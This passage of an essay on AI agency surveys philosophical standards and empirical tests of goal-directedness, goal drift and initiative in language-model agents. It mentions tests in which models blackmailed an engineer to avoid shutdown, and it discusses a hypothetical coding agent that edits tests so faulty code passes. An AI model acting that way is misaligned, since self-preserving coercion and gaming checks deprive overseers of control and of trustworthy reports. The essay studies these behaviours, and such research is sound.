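Acting on the world strengthens the case for asymmetry. An agent that runs overnight decides which files to open and change, and the results affect what it does next. Barandiaran and Almendros could accept this and still deny that the agent fully meets the condition, because they think an action in the strict sense has to be subject to the system's own norms.

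Persistent memory affects individuality most. Barandiaran and Almendros object that a language model is not the product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. That is true of the fixed weights but not of a whole agent that keeps notes, because the notes it writes change how it works, and its work leads to more notes. This is at least a little like the way habits sustain themselves. Barandiaran and Almendros compare such systems to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. But he already has a life to protect, and the notes only help him act on what matters to him.

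A coding agent's survival doesn't depend on how well it does its job. If its notes are useless, it will do the job badly, but the company will keep the servers running and can start another copy tomorrow. The tests in which models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown don't change this, because a model can act as if it wants to survive even when its survival doesn't depend on anything it does. Adding memory and tools therefore doesn't defeat the argument against agency, but the argument now depends almost entirely on normativity, the requirement that an agent have something at stake in what it does.

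A harder case would be an agent that had to earn the money for its own computing, would shut down permanently if the money ran out, and learned to prevent that. It would have something at stake, and its own activity would keep it running. But its designers would have created this arrangement, so enactivists might reasonably disagree about whether the resulting norms were its own. Barandiaran and Almendros leave open the possibility of a genuinely digital form of agency.

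### Floridi's agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi uses a far more permissive standard and describes systems like ChatGPT as "agency without intelligence". In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders proposed three criteria for agency, which Fourie sets out. The system and its environment must be able to act on each other. The system must also be able to change its own state when nothing has just acted on it, and to change the rules by which its state changes. None of these criteria requires beliefs, understanding or a body to maintain.

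This standard is attractive because a court or an engineer can ask what a system did, and who should answer for it, without first deciding whether it has a mind. The enactivists object that it erases the difference between actions and other events. Barandiaran and Almendros compare reaching for a bicycle with being blown towards it by the wind. Both end at the bicycle, but only the first is an action, and they don't think a system's output is an action just because the system produced it. They also object that Floridi's account gives no good reason to deny that language models are intelligent. They would reverse his phrase and call the models "(collective) intelligence without agency", since the models draw on an enormous store of human writing. The first objection is more damaging, because a standard of agency should distinguish actions from other events.

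### Five systems under every standard

The table applies each standard to the five systems, including AlphaZero after training and a coding agent that keeps notes.

| System | Intentional stance | Beliefs and desires | Graded profile | Enactivist conditions | Floridi's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely: a mechanical rule predicts it as well | No | Little beyond a fixed response | No | No: it changes state only when the temperature does |
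| Sponge larva | Yes | Probably not | Low: pursues goals but can't plan | Yes | Yes, if its rules of response can change |
| Robot vacuum cleaner | Yes | Doubtful: it has a map but one fixed aim | Low: some learning, and starts by itself | No | Yes, if updating its map changes its rules |
| AlphaZero | Yes | Disputed | Strong planning, but no effect outside the game | No | No: its rules no longer change |
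| Coding agent | Yes | Disputed | Strong planning, real effects, partial autonomy | No | Yes, if its notes change its rules |

Whether AlphaZero acts for reasons depends mainly on what acting for reasons requires, not on how well it plays. Dung reports the philosopher Patrick Butlin's argument that a system acts for reasons if it represents the results of its actions and the value of those results, and chooses on that basis. Dung regards this as an advanced form of goal-directedness and thinks acting for reasons also requires the ability to reflect on those reasons, which AlphaZero lacks. A coding agent can at least write criticisms of its own plan and then change the plan, but that doesn't show that the criticism caused the change.

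The vacuum cleaner comes closer to the enactivist conditions than the table suggests, since many robot vacuums return to a dock when the battery runs low, which resembles self-maintenance. However, the manufacturer chose the threshold, and recharging doesn't build or repair the machine the way feeding builds a bacterium.

### Disagreements about facts and about the word

One way to tell whether a disagreement is about facts is to ask whether the two sides expect different things to happen. An enactivist counts the sponge larva as an agent but not the coding agent, while someone comparing profiles ranks the coding agent far higher on planning. Yet both know that the larva can't fix software and that the coding agent doesn't build its own body. No experiment would settle this, because they disagree only about which of these differences the word "agent" should mark. The same is largely true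 of Floridi's "agency without intelligence" and Barandiaran's "intelligence without agency". Both accept that ChatGPT performs tasks without step-by-step control, and neither credits it with a mind like a person's. Gardner and Baulin suggest using two words, "agentic" for AI systems that give the impression of pursuing goals by themselves and "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves.

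The disputed verdicts on beliefs and desires are different, because evidence could change them. It is a factual question whether a coding agent keeps working towards the same result when someone rewords its instructions, and whether a representation of that result inside the model helps to cause its choices or the agent is following habits that happened to earn reward. Whether notes from Monday change how an agent works on Thursday is also a factual question, although whether such a change amounts to new "rules" in Floridi's sense depends partly on what the word means.

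Calling a product an agent may encourage people to blame it instead of its maker, so a dispute about the word can have consequences. Dominic Martin, an ethicist at the same symposium, recommended starting from the practical question, such as responsibility, governance or moral status, and, according to Facal's report, advised against using one framework for everything. A company deciding whether to leave a coding agent alone with its database needs to know what the agent will pursue and what it can alter, so the intentional stance and a graded profile are the right tools. A system that fails the enactivist standard could still delete the records. Blaming an agent requires more, probably including the ability to reconsider its aims in light of reasons, which Sebo calls rational agency. For moral status, the belief-desire and enactivist standards are more useful, because they bear on whether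 anything is at stake for the agent.

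## Testing whether a system pursues goals

Four tests help to show whether a system is pursuing a goal. An investigator can check whether a proposed goal predicts what the system does, whether the system uses its abilities to reach that goal, whether anything inside the model represents the goal and a route to it, and whether the system's preferences form a consistent ranking. This order makes sense because there is little point in searching inside a model for a goal that predicts nothing about its behaviour.

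### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a numerical measure based on Dennett's intentional stance, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Its example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of squares, sees cheese to its left or right, and moves one way or the other.

To score the mouse, an investigator first picks a goal to test, here getting the cheese. The next step is to work out how a mouse with that goal would behave at every level of competence. For each level, the investigator takes the most random behaviour that still achieves that much success, so the prediction assumes nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. With a single decision, this gives each option a probability proportional to exp(*βU*), where *U* is how well the option serves the goal on average and *β* stands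 for competence. When *β* is 0 the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it becomes almost certain to take the better option. The score is the accuracy of the best of these predictions minus the accuracy of guessing at random:

MEG = max over *β* of E[ Σ ( log₂ *P*(*d* | *s*, *β*) − log₂(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *P*(*d* | *s*, *β*) is the predicted probability of *d*, the option the system takes in situation *s*; *n* is the number of options; Σ is the sum over the system's decisions; and E is the average over what the system actually does.

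If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 1, whose logarithm is 0. A random guess gives it a probability of ½, whose logarithm is −1, so the mouse scores 0 − (−1) = 1 bit. If the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, and the average logarithm is 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72. The score is −0.72 − (−1) = 0.28 bits. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, so their figures for the first two mice are 0.69 and 0.19.

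The score drops sharply, from 1 to 0.28, for a mouse that gets the cheese four times out of five. This is because it measures evidence that the mouse isn't choosing at random, and one success in a two-way choice is weak evidence. Ten trials with the perfect mouse favour the goal over chance as the explanation by about 1,000 to 1, while ten typical trials with the 80% mouse favour it by only about 7 to 1. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions and options, so a score from a long task isn't comparable with one from a short task.

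Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because its failures aren't random either. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random results a negative score would fix this. A bigger problem is that a thermostat gets the maximum score, because MEG compares a goal with random choice and not with the best mechanical description. Earlier work by Orseau and colleagues comes closer to the second comparison, because it weighs the hypothesis that a system is an agent against the hypothesis that it is "just a device".

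An investigator who doesn't know a system's goal can search for the one that best fits its behavior, but the search can settle on the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a small simulated world where a walker has to reach a goal region without stepping off a cliff. As they widened the region, the score for the true goal fell because more routes succeeded by luck. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the walker went to the nearest part of the region, so its goal appeared to be only those squares.

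If the search for a goal counts the system's own actions as outcomes it might want, every system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed, because it "wants" to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that scoring a language model against the text it writes would reveal little. They avoid the problem by testing goals that concern something other than the actions, such as where the cheese ends up. But if the search leaves out the outcome the system is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low, so a low score doesn't show that the system has no goal.

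Computing MEG also requires running many alternative behaviours in the same environment, and MacDermott and colleagues did this only in tiny environments. Nobody is likely to do it for an agent with access to a company's records. The method is still useful for informal judgements, because the investigator has to specify the goal, the outcome and how often that outcome would occur by chance.

### Separating effort from skill

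MEG mixes goals with ability. A hungry mouse with a poor sense of smell might find the cheese only 60% of the time and score 0.03 bits, little better than a mouse with no interest in cheese. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model with what it could do if it tried. They define goal-directedness as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and score it as follows:

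GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

A model that uses all its ability scores 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0. A score above 1 would mean the investigator underestimated the model's ability.

The hard part is finding out what the model could do. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test those separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading is off by roughly 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block, and the researchers record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by a model that makes errors of that size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest.

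Suppose towers built from random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, and the model's skill at measuring should let it reach 16.8 cm. If its towers average 15.9 cm, it scores 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5, meaning it achieved half of the improvement over chance that its measuring skill should allow.

Gemini 1.5 Pro took less care than it could have in a task that required measuring five blocks and building two towers of similar height. It measured each block once and got readings from 5.26 to 11.32 cm. The 11.32 cm reading was at least 1.3 cm too high, since no block was taller than 10 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but continued with "for now, I'll proceed" and built a poor pair of towers. In a run of the tallest-tower task, however, the same model measured the two leading blocks four times each and built the best possible tower.

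Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro. The other models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The two GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan it. This gap lowered their scores. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score measures a fairly general property of each model.

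Poor results could also have come from the longer context. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single conversation, and the models usually did better than when they had to organise the work themselves. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. Everitt and colleagues mention another explanation, that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly. In that case, a model that seems not to be trying may be pursuing a different goal, like a person who wants to do a job well but also wants to go home.

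These models are old, and there appears to be no published rerun on newer ones. The study also left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) provide a partial update in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They asked seven more recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. When they added an appeal to make a strong effort, a panel of language models preferred the result 76.8% of the time. The companion post *Do LLMs have desires* reports that a similar appeal did not improve scores on GPQA, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, which test science, mathematics and programming. Newer models may therefore already do their best when there is a correct answer, but not in open-ended writing. However, the appeal also made the essays and reports longer, which would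 exaggerate the difference if the panel favors longer text.

### Looking inside the model

A system can pursue a goal and still fail because it is wrong about its surroundings, just as someone who hurries to the wrong platform still wants to catch the train. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures become unreliable under this kind of uncertainty and when goals are coarse or underspecified. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore examined what a model represents while it pursues a goal. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes drawn as text, one step at a time, with the whole maze in view.

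The model's behaviour gave some evidence of a goal. It did about equally well when the researchers rotated or mirrored a maze or swapped the start and the goal, so it wasn't relying on a habit such as heading right. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when they removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

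They then used probing, the technique used earlier to recover the board from the Othello model. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, and trained a probe to predict from them whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor.

The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. Its best estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes, but it often missed walls. This imprecise map accounts for some of the model's mistakes, since 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the decoded map. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the wrong moves would be right on a random map that was equally imprecise.

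Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once. Before the model had written any reasoning, it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. After the reasoning, it was much better at predicting the next move (66%, up from 42% before) but worse at predicting long sequences. Arghal and colleagues think reasoning shifts the model's focus from the overall layout to the immediate choice.

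The probes show that the model carries information about the goal and about its upcoming moves, but not that this information guides what it does. To test whether it does, the researchers replaced some activations with those from a maze where the agent or goal was elsewhere, and checked whether the model's moves changed. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either in the text of the maze or just before the model named its move. Replacing them in a single layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The map may be involved in choosing moves, but this experiment doesn't establish that it is.

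Finding the goal's location in the activations is also not very surprising, because the prompt contained it. As with the Othello board, representing where the goal is is not the same as wanting to reach it.

The study also shows how easily a flexible analysis can find a fit. When Arghal and colleagues used the single most likely decoded map, it predicted the model's moves less accurately than the real maze did in nearly every condition. They then counted a move as correct if it suited any of several plausible positions for the agent and the goal, and the decoded maps did better than the real maze. This may reflect uncertainty in the model, as they suggest, but allowing more positions makes more moves count as correct whatever the model is doing.

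### Whether preferences fit together

In the maze test, the researchers chose the goal. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that nobody had assigned. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question, and swapped the order of the options because models sometimes favour one letter.

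They then tried to explain all of a model's choices with one ranking. In their statistical model, the value of each outcome varies randomly around an average *μ* with variance *σ*², and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

where Φ converts the gap between the two averages into a probability between 0 and 1. If this formula also predicts choices that the researchers held back when fitting it, the preferences are coherent.

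Larger models had more coherent preferences. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, the horse to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three options, but the largest models produced one less than 1% of the time. They also valued gambles at roughly the average value of the possible results. When the researchers asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of these values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

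That figure depends heavily on the wording of the question. The models had to say which of two reports about the world they would prefer, and the question didn't say that choosing one group meant the other would die. In an independent rerun of the published code, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about 6.2 American lives under the original wording. When each option also stated that the other group dies, the ratio fell to 1.7. The countries kept their order, but most of the gap disappeared. The new wording describes different states of the world, so the values ought to change somewhat, but for the same reason the original ratio doesn't show what GPT-4o would do if it had to choose whom to save. Mazeika and colleagues found stable rankings across other languages, phrasings and labels, but rewording the same question doesn't remove an ambiguity in its meaning.

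Forced choices are also hard to interpret because a model may favour one label regardless of the option attached to it. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money when the sum rose to $10,000 and the car when it fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" expresses indifference, and they count such cases as ties, which makes the ranking fit better. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) applies a stricter standard, under which an indifferent model with no label bias should give each label half of the probability. By that standard, GPT-4o is biased towards "A", though it may also be indifferent. Its different choices at $10,000 and $1,000 are good evidence that it has a preference as well as a bias. But a bias can hide a weak preference, and averaging over both orders makes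 the choices look more orderly than they were.

A model may also have more than one ranking. Suppose it uses three equally often: kayak, horse, parrot; horse, parrot, kayak; and parrot, kayak, horse. Two thirds of the time, it will prefer the kayak to the horse, and it will prefer the horse to the parrot and the parrot to the kayak just as often. Together these preferences form a cycle, although each ranking is consistent. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that a mixture of rankings often explained the inconsistencies of seven models better than one ranking plus noise. A single ranking fitted to a model's choices could therefore be an average that matches none of the rankings the model uses.

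The most important objection is that a preference expressed in a questionnaire may have no effect on anything else. Zhou and Ackerman first confirmed that their seven models had coherent preferences. Rankings fitted to some of the models' choices predicted 94.4% of the choices held back. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay or translation won a competition. The model ranked some of these outcomes high and others low. The judges, who didn't know which outcome each piece was for, preferred the work done for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

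The models could have done better work, since the appeal to effort improved it. They also didn't ignore the sponsor. When the prize was funding for a harmful cause, the judges preferred their work over work with no cause attached only 40.5% of the time. Equal quality across the other causes doesn't prove that the models lack preferences, since a conscientious professional also writes equally well for every client. But it does show that a ranking can be coherent without motivating extra effort. Zhou and Ackerman also describe work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. Coherence is therefore evidence of a stable pattern of evaluation, but it takes a separate experiment to show that the pattern affects action.

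### Whether an agent keeps to its goal

A long task can show whether an agent returns to its goal after distractions or gradually starts doing something else, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had agents manage a simulated investment fund. For example, an agent told to maximise profit might face pressure from news reports and staff emails to lower carbon emissions, but no order to change its goal. The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests in line with its goal without pressure, minus the share under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

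All four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal and pressure towards profit, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A more emphatic instruction reduced drift considerably, and in the hardest setting the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues found signs that agents increasingly copy patterns in their context as it grows, so an agent that has bought green stocks for twenty rounds may buy more because its context contains those earlier purchases.

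Newer models drift much less but are still vulnerable to this kind of copying. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (*Inherited Goal Drift*, 2026) repeated the experiment with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 rounds. They then had the same models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted. Several continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, the goal changed partway through. Most models recognised the right goal and invested new money to match it, but failed to sell the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently made a full recovery.

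These failures show that the models could state the goal correctly while acting on something else. They also matter in practice because agents often continue work from subagents or from their own earlier notes.

Longer runs can fail more abruptly. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, describes a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes gets stuck in a "meltdown" loop, from which it rarely recovers. The loops don't clearly coincide with the context window filling up, so lack of memory doesn't fully explain them. *ContextEcho* (2026) used 57 real coding sessions and found that even leading models can drift from their usual assistant manner, though this can happen without a change of goal.

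Apparent drift can have different causes. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes an agent whose later contexts no longer contain the goal from one that retains the goal but loses track of what the goal refers to. In the second case, a coding agent might retain the instruction to repair a file but repair the wrong one. A change of course may also be sensible. If an agent asked to fix a login fault rewrites the whole login module, it may have found that the fault affected all of it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) concludes that there is still no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation. A drift score therefore depends partly on the investigator's view of what the goal permitted.

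### Skill, obedience and goals fitted afterwards

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. The agent can't find the fault quickly, so it edits the tests until the faulty program passes. An observer concludes that the agent wants a high score and doesn't care whether the program works.

The agent may not have been good enough to repair the program. Everitt's method would be to give it the fault by itself, with no tests to edit. If it fails, the original episode is weak evidence about its goals. If it succeeds easily, it had the skill and took a shortcut anyway. Skill can also be mistaken for a goal when the agent does well, because a brilliant repair doesn't show what the agent would do if the work became tedious or somebody distracted it.

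The agent may also have been obeying the user, who asked for passing tests. To check, the investigator could ask for a working program and mention that a colleague will run different tests. If the agent now leaves the tests alone, its aim came from the wording of the request. If it keeps editing them although this no longer serves the request, the aim probably came from somewhere else, such as a habit that training rewarded. Everitt's score and the drift scores both measure how well a system pursues the goal it was given, so a high score is a reason to trust it with a task. They don't measure whether a goal given to a system can also be its own.

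The observer's explanation is also weak because it would have fit any result. If the agent had repaired the program properly, the observer could have said that it was behaving well to earn a higher score later. To avoid this problem, the investigator can write down in advance how an agent aiming only for a high score would act differently in a new situation from one aiming for a working program. For example, the investigator could include a fault that none of the tests detect and offer no credit for fixing it. An agent aiming only for a high score should ignore the fault, while one aiming for a working program should repair it or at least report it.

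## Testing for initiative: who chose the task

An agent can spend days skilfully pursuing a goal it had no part in choosing. To judge its initiative, we need to know who chose the work. Usually a person chose some of it and the agent chose the rest. Chai and Railton observe that people still specify most of the goals of AI agents, which are free only to form subgoals and carry out plans. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go, and the car works out how to get there. Humans and other natural agents, by contrast, also revise their end goals.

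### A ladder of initiative

There are several steps between answering a question and choosing what to live for. The table sets out five steps, using the example of an agent that works for a bakery.

| Step | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | The owner asks what flour cost in March, and the agent looks it up | Withhold the question and check that nothing happens |
| Choosing means | Asked for a chart of flour prices, the agent writes a short program to draw it | Take away the usual tool and see whether the agent gets the same result another way |
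| Setting subgoals | Asked why profits fell, the agent first reconstructs some missing invoices | Supply the invoices in advance and see whether the agent skips that step |
| Choosing tasks within a mandate | Told to look after the accounts, the agent notices that a supplier charged twice and drafts a complaint | Plant some problems without listing them, then repeat with clean accounts, and see whether the agent finds the real problems and invents none |
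| Choosing ends | Told to look after the accounts, the agent starts compiling a history of the street | Reword or withdraw the mandate and see whether the agent keeps returning to the project |

Only choosing tasks and choosing ends count as initiative, because everything on the lower steps serves a specific request. Reconstructing the invoices isn't initiative, because the agent does it only to answer the owner's question, even though she never mentioned them. Drafting the complaint to the supplier is initiative because nobody asked for it, but it is limited because the owner did ask the agent to look after the accounts. Taking up the history of the street would be full initiative. Working out the hidden objective of a game wouldn't count, because the game's designer put it there.

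A subgoal can be hard to tell apart from a task within a mandate. It helps to ask whether the request has an end point. A request to explain the fall in profits is finished once the owner has an explanation, but looking after the accounts is never finished, so someone has to keep deciding what to do next.

A task's place on the ladder doesn't depend on its difficulty. Drafting a complaint about a double charge is easy, but it ranks higher than some of the hardest intellectual work machines have done.

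### Who chose what in the 3-SAT result

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture of computer science with "no human input", which sounds like a high degree of initiative.

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions, each offering three ways to meet it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find out whether any assignment of true and false to the *n* variables meets every condition at once. Trying all the combinations takes up to 2^*n* attempts. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm, however clever, needs more than 2^(*δn*) steps on the hardest problems, for some fixed number *δ* above zero. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes this, because its exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of *n* as *n* grows.

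The problem came from two people, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 (Voss, 2026, *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*). In its statement on the result's origins, Anthropic writes that an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens, but doesn't identify who set the model to work on 3-SAT. "No human input" most naturally describes the search for the algorithm, since a model produces nothing until it receives some text. An OpenAI model independently reached a similar result at about the same time. That coincidence would be much less strange if both companies were giving their models famous open problems than if each model had picked 3-SAT from everything it might have worked on.

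The hypothesis also fixed the standard of success, since any algorithm that fast refutes it. The result has no other obvious use, because according to Voss the algorithm beats trying every combination only when a problem has more than 10^10000 variables. Its importance therefore depends on a question that human theorists had asked. Models applied the standard but did not choose it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as stating that AI models wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets software check each step, and that other instances of the same models reviewed it.

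The model chose the method. A search of that length almost certainly involved many intermediate aims, such as approaches to try and smaller results to prove. Anthropic's researchers joined only afterwards, to improve the presentation. The algorithm also counts a problem's solutions, which is more than the refutation required. The model may have added counting as an objective, but it could equally be a by-product of the method, since any algorithm that counts solutions also shows whether there are any.

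Anthropic doesn't state who decided that the work was finished. The problem had an obvious stopping point, and a model that stopped there would have recognised an endpoint that someone else had set.

On this evidence, the model was setting subgoals. It would count as choosing tasks within a mandate if someone had asked the model only to find something important in complexity theory and it had chosen to work on 3-SAT. It would begin to look like choosing ends if someone had given the model a different job and it had kept returning to 3-SAT.

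A comparable case has a fuller record of the human contribution. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. According to Anthropic, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents and found a new lower bound. Most of his messages were variants of "keep going" or "believe in yourself", which Anthropic thinks helped the model overcome its initial scepticism. Sumner contributed no mathematics, but he chose the problem and told the model to continue after it first stopped. Claude showed a little initiative at the end, when it volunteered to write up the finding as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

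Google DeepMind reported in October 2026, according to Decrypt, that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The other 12% or so measures weak autonomy, since a person may have assigned all of those changes. The 88% is hard to place on the ladder because it could include changes where an engineer picked the task, rejected a bad method or wrote a few lines. A better measure of initiative would be the share of changes that an agent proposed unasked and an engineer accepted.

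### Agents with no task

Another approach is to remove the task and see what an agent does. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each, telling them in the prompt that they had no external task and could do what they wanted. The agents could save notes to a lasting memory and send messages to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations. After each response, the harness started the agent again with that response as a private note to itself. Each run lasted ten cycles.

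Every agent found something to do. In seven of the 18 runs, the agents set themselves projects. One agent, based on OpenAI's o3, drew on the behaviour of ant colonies to invent a search algorithm in which simulated ants also leave a repellent scent. It wrote a program to test the idea and, because it couldn't run code, traced the program in its reasoning and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. For example, an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted the first thing it would do in its next cycle and then did something else. In the remaining seven runs, the agents turned to philosophy, mainly about their own nature. Every GPT-5 and o3 agent took up a project, and every Claude Opus 4.1 agent took up philosophy. No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running past the end of its session.

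Nobody chose these activities for the agents, but the prompt did much to produce them. It described each agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and instructed it that it "must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. It also explained that the agent existed in cycles and kept its memories between them, which made its own existence a natural topic for reflection. The operator contributed too, by telling the Gemini agent, when it asked about its purpose, that the aim was to see "what emerges" if an agent can look into anything it likes. The agent then chose emergence as its first topic.

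Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation for the patterns. The consistency of some models is less striking than it sounds, because he used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which leave little randomness in the choice of words. But low temperature can't fully explain the consistency, since Grok 4 ran at 0 and showed a different pattern in each of its three runs.

Agents do much less when the prompt is less detailed. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten models in simulated public-service offices, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. The files contained pending reviews, gaps in the data and other problems for an agent to work on. In 1,800 runs, the prompt was something like "Do what you want." The agents read the records in 96.9% of these runs, but in 80.3% they reached the time or turn limit without writing a file. Only 18.7%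 of the runs produced a document or a self-chosen task, compared with 86.0% when the prompt asked for a short summary of the files. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction.

Both studies tested Claude Sonnet 4. It stayed active for all ten cycles in each of Szeider's runs, but it produced something in only 32.2% of Kozachek and Srivastava's open-ended runs, where it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. It could stop because their harness included an action for finishing, whereas Szeider's harness started the agent again after every response. The studies differ in other ways, but the same model can evidently seem more driven in one study than in another.

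Activity alone is a poor measure of initiative. Apertus-8B, a small open model, produced something in 90.0% of its open-ended runs, but in 52% of them it wrote only boilerplate.

Kozachek and Srivastava also tried a prompt closer to a mandate, "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." Nine of the models worked on one of the planted problems in only 3.1% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 in this test, did so in 87%, although in 35% of its runs it wrote a file that contradicted the records. The newer model was far more likely to choose tasks within a mandate, but it didn't always carry them out correctly. Most of the ten models were small or old by late 2026, so their low scores are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The agents also couldn't ask a user anything, and the files changed only when the agents changed them, so the study couldn't detect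 an agent that takes the initiative when something happens.

### Copies of a model talking to each other

Anthropic has removed the task differently, by connecting two copies of a model and letting them talk. Asterisk's *Claude Finds God* describes the company's surprise when behaviour its researchers knew from online transcripts appeared in ordinary experiments. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarises later tests from Anthropic's April 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns, opening with variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

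The most common topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), performativity for Opus 4.6 and uncertainty for Mythos Preview. Opus 4.1 ended 32% of its conversations in a "bliss" state of capital letters, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis, which disappeared from the 4.5 generation onwards. Sonnet 4.6 ended 66% by trading single emojis, and 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations ended in a circular discussion of how the conversation couldn't end.

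Nobody assigned these topics, but the tests are weak evidence of initiative because each copy always had a message to answer. The harness kept every conversation going for 30 turns, even if both copies had already said goodbye, which helps explain the circular endings. Anthropic reports that in automated interviews Mythos Preview expressed a preference for being able to end conversations. That preference fits the circular endings, but the model was again only answering, because the interviewer had raised the subject.

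### Timers and invitations

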